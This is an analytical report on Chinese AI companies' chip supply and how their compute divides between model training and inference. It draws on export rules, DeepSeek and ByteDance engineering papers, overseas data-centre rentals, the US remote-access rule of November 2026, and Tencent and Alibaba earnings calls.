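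### What buyers could get

The mix also depends on what companies were allowed to buy. From October 2022 to October 2023, the best Nvidia chips China could legally buy were the A800 and H800, both good at training. An American regulation changed in October 2023, and after that the best was the H20, which is good at decode. The change in chips therefore doesn't by itself show that Chinese companies switched from training to inference.

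The purchases are still good evidence of demand for inference, because Chinese companies would hardly have chosen to buy 1.5 million H20s without a lot of inference to run. But they are weak evidence that these companies wanted less training, since the companies couldn't legally buy a better Nvidia chip for it.

The chips Chinese companies have can differ greatly from the ones they want, as happened with the H200. It has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, and more bandwidth. The United States began considering export licences for it in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Chinese government then held back most of the imports. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong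 Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Those 600,000 chips have more arithmetic capacity than all the A800s, H800s and H20s in the table combined. If Chinese officials let them in, the total arithmetic capacity we calculated earlier for five chip types would grow by more than half, even if the companies didn't change their plans for training and inference.

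In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is at least 750,000 yuan, or about $112,000, per chip. The price shows that buyers were short of powerful chips, but not whether they wanted them for training or inference, because the H200 is excellent at both.

Chinese officials may also have influenced which chips companies use for training and which for inference. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. It reported that the total might be under 200,000 and that officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. If that report is right, some of the pattern in the job postings and at Zhipu may now reflect policy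 as well as engineering. Companies would also have a reason to say their H200s are for training, whatever they later use them for.

Supply from Nvidia then became even less certain. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. It said it had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

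Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, or about $12,000 per card. That equals a quarter of Rhodium's forecast for all Chinese AI capital spending in 2026, although the companies may receive and pay for the cards over a longer period. Nvidia built other recent cards in this line without NVLink, so the companies probably didn't order these mainly for large training runs. Of all the purchases described here, this one points most strongly toward inference. But the companies couldn't get enough H200s when they ordered, and they might otherwise have bought a different mix.

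Huawei's output also depends on supply, mainly of high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive memory used in most AI chips. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. Epoch AI thinks it did so because China made little high-bandwidth memory at the start of 2026 but plenty of a slower kind, and slow memory affects prefill least. Huawei is saving the faster memory for the 950DT, which Epoch AI describes as meant for work that needs more bandwidth, such as decode. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* instead calls the 950DT "training-focused".

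Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 depends on which memory Huawei can get. Huawei would make 750,000 950PRs with the slower kind, 430,000 910Cs mostly with foreign memory it had stockpiled or smuggled in, and 320,000 950DTs with new Chinese or smuggled memory. Half of Huawei's output would then be a chip designed for inference, mostly because of what Chinese memory factories can produce and only secondarily because of what customers need.

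### Budgets for 2027

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to people who spoke to Reuters (published by AsiaOne, December 2026). The immediate cause was the US rule of November 2026, which restricts their use of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, compared with total capital spending of 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad. All three companies are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule before deciding how much to move.

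| Company | Where more of the money may go |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, a chip designer it backs; Huawei remains its largest Chinese supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, along with Huawei and Cambricon |

Cloud providers that move their budgets to Chinese suppliers may get their chips late, or get only some of them. The sources said that Chinese factories can't keep up with demand, and the US rules also make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Three of the sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent's spending to fall in 2027.

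This shift will make chip type a worse guide to how chips are used. Chinese developers rented many of the Nvidia chips abroad to train models. If Tencent replaces some of them with Huawei chips, an analyst who treats Chinese chips as inference chips will report a move away from training, even though Tencent may only be trying to do the same training on different chips.

The shift to Huawei chips could also change how spending divides between training and inference, even if the companies want the same work done. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000. Per dollar, the two chips provide about the same memory bandwidth, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic. Moving to Huawei would therefore make training much more expensive and leave the cost of decode about the same.

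If a company spent 100 yuan on B300s, 20 for training and 80 for decode, it would have to spend 68 yuan on 950DTs to get the same arithmetic for training, while decode would still cost 80. Training's share of the chip budget would rise from 20% to 46%, although the company would be training no more than before. If it kept its total at 100 yuan and still spent 80 on decode, the 20 left for training would buy less than a third of the arithmetic. The real gap may be wider, because Cunningham's ratios suggest that Huawei chips lose more of their peak speed in training than Nvidia's do.

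## Cluster sizes and shared machines in the companies' engineering papers

Engineers sometimes publish technical papers with details that their companies' financial accounts leave out, such as how many chips worked together on one job, how long the job took and what it was for. DeepSeek has described both how it trains its models and how it serves users, so we can compare the two directly. ByteDance has published more about training than about serving users.

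### How many chips a training run uses

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's later hardware paper, reports a training cluster of 2,048 H800s. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from the technical report. That is about 57 days on the whole cluster, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Like other figures for training a single model, this total excludes the experiments that came first.

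These numbers are consistent with each other. At six operations per weight per token, training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the chip-hours gives 327 trillion operations a second per chip, about a third of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision. That is near the top of the range Denain and Wu assumed for pre-training.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V3's successor, which comes in two sizes. The larger V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. Pre-training both took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 3.7 times as many as V3. On H800s running as efficiently as they did for V3, that would take 10.4 million chip-hours, or seven months on V3's cluster, so DeepSeek probably used a larger cluster or faster chips.

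ByteDance has trained on much larger clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects failures during training and restarts the job. It covers two models that ByteDance pre-trained on a cluster of 9,600 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. One job lasted three months and spent up to 97% of that time on useful training.

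| Company and model | Chips used at once | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 | 57 days | 2.8 million |
| ByteDance, over 70 billion weights, all used for every token | 9,600 | 3 months | About 21 million |
| ByteDance, over 200 billion weights, mixture of experts | Up to 9,600 | 1 month | Up to 7 million |
| ByteDance, 175 billion weights (an earlier model) | 12,288 | – | – |
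| Meituan LongCat 2.0 | Over 50,000 slower Chinese chips | About 33 days (estimate) | About 40 million |

ByteDance's three-month job used more than seven times as many chip-hours as V3, and it was one of many jobs. Wan and colleagues collected statistics on 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months, or roughly 8,600 a day, and most of them must have been small. If the average job had used one eight-chip machine for an hour, the jobs together would have used 6 million chip-hours, less than a third of the three-month job's total. At ten hours each, they would have used 62 million, three times that job's total. The count fits the finding that final runs take a minority of research compute, but we would need to know the jobs' sizes to confirm it.

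Even the large jobs were partly experiments. ByteDance's engineers interrupted training jobs 9,582 times in those three months to change code or data, and one job on 1,000 chips consisted of 28 runs in ten days. Engineers kept improving the software during the one-month job, and at its best point the chips did 1.58 times as much useful arithmetic as at the start. An estimate that converts operations into chip-hours at a single rate, as ours did for V4, can easily be wrong by that much.

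### ByteDance's largest model

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had begun training a model with as many as 10 trillion weights. The story, republished by Ars Technica as *ByteDance trains massive AI model in bid to rival Anthropic* (2026), cites three people with knowledge of the matter, one of whom said that the model was in pre-training, which typically takes three to six months. Reuters couldn't verify the report. A day earlier, 陈 and 高 (2026), in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, had reported that ByteDance was discussing a model of more than 5 trillion weights, that the plan was at an early stage, and that the company might never release the result.

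None of these reports gives a number of chips, and the model's size alone isn't enough to work it out. Suppose the model has 10 trillion weights, uses the same fraction of them per token as V4-Pro, and is trained on the same amount of text. It would need about 51 million H800-hours, or 24,000 H800s for three months or 12,000 for six. But according to Yicai, ByteDance's model division, Seed, believes that leading laboratories abroad may train on nearly 200 trillion tokens. With that much text, the same model would need 140,000 H800s for three months or 70,000 for six.

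For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a single cluster that ByteDance wants for research and development, built with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. ByteDance might therefore have enough computing power for such a run, but the reports don't connect the model with that cluster.

### DeepSeek's serving chips and its training cluster

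In March 2025, DeepSeek published an account of one day of serving V3 and R1, its reasoning model built on V3. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reposts the account, the service used 278 machines (2,224 chips) at its peak and 226.75 machines (1,814 chips) on average, with eight H800s in each machine. Over the 24 hours, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

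If every day of the year were like that one, the chip-hours would be:

*serving: 1,814 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 15.9 million*

*training V3: 2,048 chips × 1,361 hours ≈ 2.8 million*

We can also compare the arithmetic. Of the input tokens, 342 billion were already cached from earlier requests, which left 266 billion to process in full. Adding the output gives 434 billion tokens a day, and each token needs about two operations for every one of the 37 billion weights in use. This ignores the extra arithmetic that long conversations need.

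| Measure | Training V3 once | Serving for a year | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 | 1,814 | 47% |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 15.9 million | 85% |
| Operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 78% |

Training and serving look about equal when measured in chips, but serving looks nearly six times as large when measured in chip-hours, because V3's training finished in two months while the service ran every day. Serving's share of operations is lower than its share of chip-hours because chips do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training.

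These comparisons leave out the rest of DeepSeek's research. At the companies Denain and Wu studied, final training runs used 10% to 23% of a year's research compute. If V3's share of DeepSeek's research compute was in the same range, research took 12 to 28 million chip-hours, and serving would be 36% to 57% of the two combined. So we can't tell whether serving or research used more computing, even for the Chinese developer that has disclosed the most about its machines.

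The result also depends on the day DeepSeek chose, which came about five weeks after the release of R1 brought it many new users. Demand could have been quite different later in the year. Token counts alone wouldn't be enough to work out how many chips DeepSeek needed later, either, because the share of input held in the cache can change. In February 2025, that share was 56%. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), an account of a biology project run largely by AI agents, reports that the agents used 75.1 billion tokens from DeepSeek's newer models, of which only 1.4 billion were not in the cache. An analyst who assumed that chips grow in proportion to tokens would greatly overestimate the machines needed for such use.

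DeepSeek may also have used the same machines for both training and serving. The 2,048 training chips would fill 256 machines, slightly fewer than the 278 that served users at the peak. 智东西 (2025) reports that all of the V3 and R1 services ran on H800s, the type that trained V3. V3's training was finished by the time of the disclosure, so DeepSeek could have had nearly all of these chips training in November and serving users on a February afternoon. If it did, adding 2,048 and 1,814 counts many of the same chips twice.

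### What a large cluster can and can't prove

A cluster of 10,000 chips suggests training, because a single pre-training job needs thousands of chips, while a chatbot can run on many separate groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model.

But each of those groups may also be large. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and a machine with eight H800s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one machine can't hold the model, let alone the caches for users' conversations. V4-Pro is bigger still, with 1.6 trillion weights.

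A mixture-of-experts model can also run more efficiently on many more chips than are needed to hold it. If each machine held the whole model, each expert would receive only a few tokens at a time, and the chips would spend most of their time reading weights from memory. DeepSeek instead spreads the experts over many machines, so that each chip holds a few experts and applies them to tokens from many users at once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a reproduction of this system on 96 H100s. The chips must constantly pass tokens to one another, so this kind of serving system also needs fast links.

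A service with many users needs many such groups. A data centre with 9,600 well-connected chips could run 100 groups of 96 just as well as it could train one model. Outsiders who know only a site's size and network type can therefore say that its owner could train large models there. Wan and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they describe a single job that used 9,600 chips for three months.

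A company using small clusters may also be training models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team further trained V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's 910C chips, adjusting all of the model's weights. The run covered at most 840 million tokens, so it took about a 40,000th of the operations used in V4-Flash's pre-training. Hundreds of such jobs can fit into a data centre that also serves customers, and outsiders would have trouble detecting them.

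Training clusters can also include weak chips. Wan and colleagues tested their recovery software on more than 16,000 Nvidia L20s, which exchange data over an ordinary PCIe connection. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* that ByteDance and other Chinese companies have recently found that they can train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. The order for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards is therefore weaker evidence of inference than it first appears.

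### Writing text in order to train

The first section classified computing by purpose, so generating text to improve a model counts as research. DeepSeek's latest training methods show how much that choice can matter.

After pre-training V4, DeepSeek made specialist versions for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each specialist learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which either software or the specialist itself scored its attempts at tasks. DeepSeek then combined the specialists' skills in one model. That model wrote its own answers, and more than ten specialists acted as teachers by showing which next tokens they would have been more likely to produce at each point. Both stages require the model to generate a lot of text before any weights change.

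Generating text for reinforcement learning involves almost the same chip calculations as serving users. DeepSeek uses the same compressed number format for both, so that the model behaves the same way in training as in the finished service. Suppose a company assigns 70 chips to its users and 30 to model development, and 20 of the 30 are generating text for reinforcement learning. Someone who could see only the chips' calculations would report 90% inference, although only 70% of the chips serve users.

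Agent training also uses machines without AI chips. A specialist model learning to write software needs somewhere to run its programs, so DeepSeek built a system of isolated test computers that run mainly on ordinary processors. One cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of them at once. Alibaba attributed part of its recent capital spending to CPUs for AI agents, and some of those CPUs might also be for training agents rather than for customers.

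Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, can require even more computing. According to Yicai's report on Seed's research plans, at least half of the 200 trillion tokens that leading laboratories abroad may use could be synthetic. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating about 1,000 trillion, presumably because developers discard most of the output.

Generating that text could take more arithmetic than training on it. At two operations per weight to write a token and six to train on one, the comparison for two models that use the same number of weights per token is:

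*generating: 2 × 1,000 trillion tokens = 2,000 trillion operations per weight*

*training: 6 × 200 trillion tokens = 1,200 trillion operations per weight*

Chip-hours can differ even more. DeepSeek's chips generated about 3.9 million tokens per chip-hour while serving V3 and R1. At that speed, 1,000 trillion tokens would take about 260 million chip-hours, 93 times as many as V3's full training. A developer could use fewer chip-hours by running a smaller model or by processing larger batches, since nobody is waiting for the answers. Still, a laboratory that did this might use more of its research computing to run models than to adjust weights.

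### How chips move between jobs

DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that it used all its machines for inference when daytime demand was high, and moved some of them to research and training at night. Inference used 278 machines at its peak, 51.25 more than the average. If DeepSeek kept all 278 available around the clock, an average of 410 chips would have been free for research and training. Over a year, that is 3.6 million chip-hours, more than all of V3's training used. An outsider who saw the service at its peak would have classified these chips as inference chips.

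Borrowed chips aren't ideal for pre-training, which has to stop if it loses a large part of its cluster every morning. They suit experiments and the text-writing stage of reinforcement learning, where each answer is a separate small job. DeepSeek has designed its software to work with borrowed chips. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a scheduler that can interrupt any task on the cluster at any time to free chips for a more urgent one. When the scheduler interrupts a model mid-answer, the system saves the tokens written so far and the key-value cache, then continues from the same place later.

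DeepSeek doesn't restart interrupted answers from scratch because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. Restarting would therefore make them too common in the training data, and the model would learn to write too little. Avoiding this bias makes it possible to train on chips that may be needed elsewhere at any moment. The description doesn't specify which tasks have priority, so we can't tell whether users or researchers get the chips when both want them.

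DeepSeek's 2026 models cost half as much outside peak hours, according to the biology project's account of its costs, which suggests that demand still falls at those times. The discount encourages customers to use chips that research could otherwise borrow, so not all spare capacity goes to training. *ROSE* (2026) takes sharing further by running the text-writing stage of reinforcement learning for agents on GPUs that are also serving users. Under that arrangement, it would be misleading to count even a single GPU as used only for training or only for inference.

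Chips can also move between models that serve customers. Alibaba sells access to many models through its cloud, and customers use some of them only occasionally. A chip reserved for one of these rarely used models sits idle most of the time. At a 2025 conference on operating systems, Xiang, Li and colleagues presented Aegaeon, a system that lets several models share a pool of chips.

Pooling can change the split. Suppose 20 rarely used models each need a chip for 5% of the day. With one chip each, they occupy 20 chips, although their combined work would fill only one. If the requests seldom arrive together, a pool of three chips might be enough, even allowing for the time it takes to load a different model. The company could then move the other 17 from inference to its researchers without buying any chips or answering fewer customer requests.

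Pooling lets a company handle the same inference use with fewer chips, and the nightly loans give researchers more computing power than their permanent cluster provides. A count of chips by their main assignment would miss both effects.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies publish papers about work that makes them look good. V3's training figures made DeepSeek famous for doing a lot with few chips. DeepSeek's account of serving its models also presented a very profitable business. According to 智东西, a day's computing cost $87,072 at rental prices, and the tokens would have brought in $562,027 if DeepSeek had sold all of them at R1's price. DeepSeek acknowledged that its real income was much lower, because its app was free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and customers got discounts at night. Neither disclosure includes the chips for DeepSeek's experiments.

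A paper's subject also determines what it includes. Wan and colleagues wrote about keeping large training jobs running, so they had no reason to count the chips behind Doubao or Douyin's recommendations. A reader who relied on such papers would think ByteDance did little except train models. Papers about serving describe the service that the engineers made more efficient, and seldom mention what the rest of the fleet was used for.

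Published cluster sizes can leave out most of a company's chips, as ByteDance's budget shows. ByteDance initially planned to spend 85 billion yuan on AI processors in 2026. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, the prices Epoch AI used for recent Huawei and Nvidia chips, that would buy between 320,000 and 630,000 chips. The 9,600-chip cluster is 1.5% to 3% of that number, and a smaller share if chips bought in earlier years are included. The cluster sizes show the minimum number of chips ByteDance could devote to one job at the time, but they don't show the maximum it could use for training or what most of its chips were doing.

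Companies may also report an achievement without giving its scale. Seed recently disclosed that it had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and said the experience would help it do larger runs on the next generation. Yicai's report doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run, so we can't tell whether this was a small test or a real shift of ByteDance's training to Chinese hardware.

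## Data centres rented abroad and the US rule of November 2026

ByteDance has looked outside China for large clusters of Nvidia's newest chips. A Chinese company can rent servers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or further away, run them over the internet from China, and bring home only the finished model. US export rules allowed this until November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted it. Tencent and Alibaba published their quarterly results that same week, so analysts could immediately ask how the restriction would affect their models and cloud sales.

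Renting was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, held that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network. BIS reached this conclusion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But in guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. So ByteDance couldn't freely buy Nvidia's best servers for a building in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or American company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance. The owner then reports the capital spending, and ByteDance usually records the rent as an operating expense.

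### How much computing Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's count of chips, which adds up every known source, puts rented capacity abroad ahead of each of the others:

| Source of chips | Middle estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign makers | Over 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
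| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

Rented machines make up about 36% of the 2.8 million total. If we hold the other three estimates fixed and vary the estimate for rented machines across its range, their share runs from a quarter to a half.

The range is wide because few owners publish the size of their clusters or name their customers. ChinaTalk listed the projects it could find, gave each a range of possible sizes, drew random values from those ranges many times, and scaled up the result to allow for projects it had missed. It had confirmed chip counts for only some of the listed projects, such as those of INF Tech, a Chinese company. The largest single uncertainty was the cluster that Oracle, an American cloud provider, runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk also asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their computing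 serves companies based in China, and none would say.

This capacity looks especially large in H100-equivalents because they measure arithmetic speed and many of the rented chips are new. If the chips were all Nvidia B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, there would be 410,000 of them. That is little more than a quarter of the number of H20s sold in China, but together they would have over four times the arithmetic speed of all those H20s.

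Analysts who count buildings measure capacity in gigawatts of power. Everlyn and colleagues forecast in September 2026 that overseas leasing by Chinese hyperscalers would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026. They put China's domestic data centres at over 24 gigawatts, so the leased sites would equal about 8% of domestic capacity. This is much lower than ChinaTalk's 36%, partly because the 24 gigawatts include buildings full of ordinary servers. The forecast also leaves out hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, presumably including Oracle's cluster in Johor, the largest item on ChinaTalk's list.

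Some chips that went to Southeast Asia may not have stayed there. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up inside China. Part of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, and the two record trade differently, since China lists where a server was made and Taiwan lists the country it ships to. Servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000–450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Counting every Nvidia server shipped to Malaysia as available for rent there would therefore include some that are now in China.

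### What the rented machines are for

In the most direct report on this question, the Financial Times said in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) on AI chips in China that year and about $6.8 billion abroad, where it wanted advanced Nvidia chips to train its models. On those figures, 55% of the planned spending was abroad.

Almost no other report divides a Chinese company's AI budget by purpose. Even in this one, 55% would be ByteDance's training share only if every machine abroad trained models and no machine in China did. If 70% of the foreign money and 20% of the domestic money went to developing models, the share would be 48%. With 40% and 10%, it would be 27%. The budget figures also describe a plan for one year's purchases, made before the United States stopped sales of the H20, and they leave out the older machines that ByteDance was already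 using.

Later reports also link ByteDance's foreign capacity to model development. ByteDance wants to use a cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for research and development. The cluster would be equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, or 9% of ChinaTalk's middle estimate for all rented capacity.

Besides training models, Chinese companies can use data centres abroad to serve people outside China. TikTok can choose videos for its users around the world faster and with fewer legal problems from machines outside China. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad, and MiniMax rents some of its computing from companies based in Singapore. A cluster in Johor might train the next Doubao model, rank TikTok videos for users in Indonesia, or do both at different times of day.

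### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use this capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as signals travel long distances. A commenter on the article disagreed, arguing that latency isn't an obstacle to training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

Latency would leave chips idle for much of a training run split between Beijing and Johor, because chips working on one run exchange results constantly. The two places are about 4,500 kilometres apart, so light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 45 milliseconds to make the round trip, and real connections take longer. But a company that rents a whole cluster can keep the run inside one building, so that only the data, the instructions and the finished model have to cross the sea.

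These transfers take little time compared with training. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, the tokens take up 132 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 29 hours. Sending back the model's 1.6 trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 21 minutes on the same connection.

Machines scattered over many countries can't work together as one cluster, which may be what ChinaTalk meant. But no known training run needs a million H100s. The more demanding version of ByteDance's rumoured 10-trillion-weight model, discussed in the previous section, needed 70,000 H800s for six months. The planned Malaysian cluster could do the same computation in about five months if its chips ran as efficiently.

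The reader's point about data is stronger, because Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, but it applies less to pre-training than to other work. Developers pre-train mostly on public text, which they can copy to Malaysia. Conversations with Chinese users are useful for post-training but harder to export. The restrictions also make it hard to answer Chinese users from Johor, since any question may contain personal information. Latency wouldn't prevent this. At the 29 tokens a second in the first section's example, a 500-token answer takes 17 seconds, so an extra tenth of a second makes little difference.

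Doubao's Chinese users are therefore probably served by data centres in China. If so, model development and foreign users take up a larger share of capacity abroad than in China, and an analyst who counted only the capacity in China would underestimate how much training these companies do.

### What the rule requires

The Commerce Department filed its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies without waiting for the 60-day public comment period to end. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on shipping chips.

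The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets out two new licence requirements. Under the first, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider these applications case by case. The second requirement covers any shipment of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports the sale. A shipment to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, may therefore need a licence even if the centre has no Chinese customers.

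A change of use also needs a licence, so operators can't avoid the first requirement by finding Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance. To find a chip's score, we multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

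*one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

A data centre would reach the threshold with about 300 B200s. A company with 760 H800s, which are as fast as H100s, could still repeat the training of DeepSeek V3, but would need five months instead of two. Pre-training the two V4 models on the same chips would take about 19 months. A frontier developer could hardly wait that long, so the threshold rules out large training runs without a licence.

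Inference is easier to fit under the limit because a service can be split across many separate copies of a model. LMSYS served DeepSeek's model on a group of 96 chips, and 760 chips would be enough for seven such groups. In theory, a company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten places. However, Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together data centres that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A large chatbot service that sends each request to the least busy site might well meet that description.

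The rule's summary gives training as the target, but a later passage also mentions "running" advanced models, and the licence requirement covers both. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt. US officials evidently thought that Chinese companies used enough foreign computing for these systems to need an exemption. The exemption also gives those companies a reason to overstate how much of their computing goes to recommendations. If ByteDance used one cluster both to rank TikTok videos and to develop language models, the operator would have to find out how much of the cluster was used for each.

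Some companies had tried to rent more capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report of 12 November that cites three unnamed people. They said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving foreign capacity and smaller AI laboratories were considering the same in Southeast Asia. The sources described demand from both cloud sellers and model developers but gave no amounts.

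### Tencent expects a slower model

If a company loses one source of chips, the effects should show which work depended on it. On 18 November, two days after the filing, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the company saw no effect on its cloud business, which was "primarily running inference", as Ganglani reports. President Martin Lau told them that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

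According to *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, Tencent's managers said that small, efficient models such as Hy4 Flash now run very well on Chinese chips. Improvements in inference had let Tencent produce far more tokens on those chips than it had thought possible a year earlier. Lau expected Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually, as Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) also reports, but the next model would need computing power before then.

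This answer is surprising because in August Lau had ranked Tencent's own model first for new computing and rental last. A company that followed this order and could use any chip for any job would respond to a shortage by renting out less. Tencent instead expected to delay the model and leave its cloud sales unchanged. Its Chinese chips probably couldn't take over the training, at least not quickly, so giving the model first use of them didn't help.

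Tencent's answer also helps to explain its advance payments for computing, about 137 billion yuan over two quarters. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), an account of the earnings call, reports that Tencent is leaving some of its prepaid computing contracts because of the rule. At least part of the money must therefore have been for capacity that the rule affects, which Tencent would have been renting abroad. Those contracts probably included computing for Hunyuan, the first purpose Tencent listed for the payments. The account gives no amount for these contracts, so most of the 137 billion yuan could still have gone to suppliers in China.

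Lau's admission is more convincing than Mitchell's reassurance, because shareholders want to hear that revenue is safe, whereas a delayed model makes Tencent look weaker against its rivals. Mitchell also spoke three months before the deadline for existing rentals, when any inference abroad could still have continued. Even so, Tencent's cloud revenue had just grown by 35%, and telling investors that nothing had changed would be risky if much of that growth depended on machines the company was about to lose.

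The answer shows where Tencent had planned to train its next model, but not how much of its computing that training would use. A company with 100,000 chips would have to give the same answer whether it rented 10,000 or 50,000 abroad for its main training run.

### Alibaba expects slower cloud growth

Alibaba, which reported a day later, described nearly the opposite effect. It told analysts to expect cloud growth of 30–45% in its next financial year, which starts in April 2027, and a return to more than 50% in 2028. According to 中财网, the market had expected more than 50% for the coming year too. Chief executive Eddie Wu said the rule would affect next year's products and services, but that it was "too early at this stage" to know what it would mean for the Qwen models.

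If Alibaba's recurring cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 30–45% instead of 50%, the company would lose between 7 and 29 billion yuan of sales in a year. This revenue was about 36.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 146 billion a year, based on AI products bringing in 17.9 billion yuan and making up 49% of it. Under the earlier assumption that each yuan of yearly revenue needs two yuan of equipment, the lost sales correspond to 15–58 billion yuan of equipment, compared with the 118 billion that Alibaba spent in the June and September quarters. The estimate is rough because the 50% was the market's forecast rather than Alibaba's, and shortages of Chinese chips may also have lowered the company's expectations.

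Alibaba's cloud seems to depend more on foreign capacity than Tencent's. Alibaba's finance chief, Xu Hong, said that a growing supply of its own T-Head chips would reduce its reliance on overseas computing. Alibaba had also planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips abroad. Most of its AI revenue in mid-2026 seems to have come from raw computing, where customers who train models may insist on Nvidia chips. If Alibaba loses cloud sales, the lost work can therefore include training by other companies.

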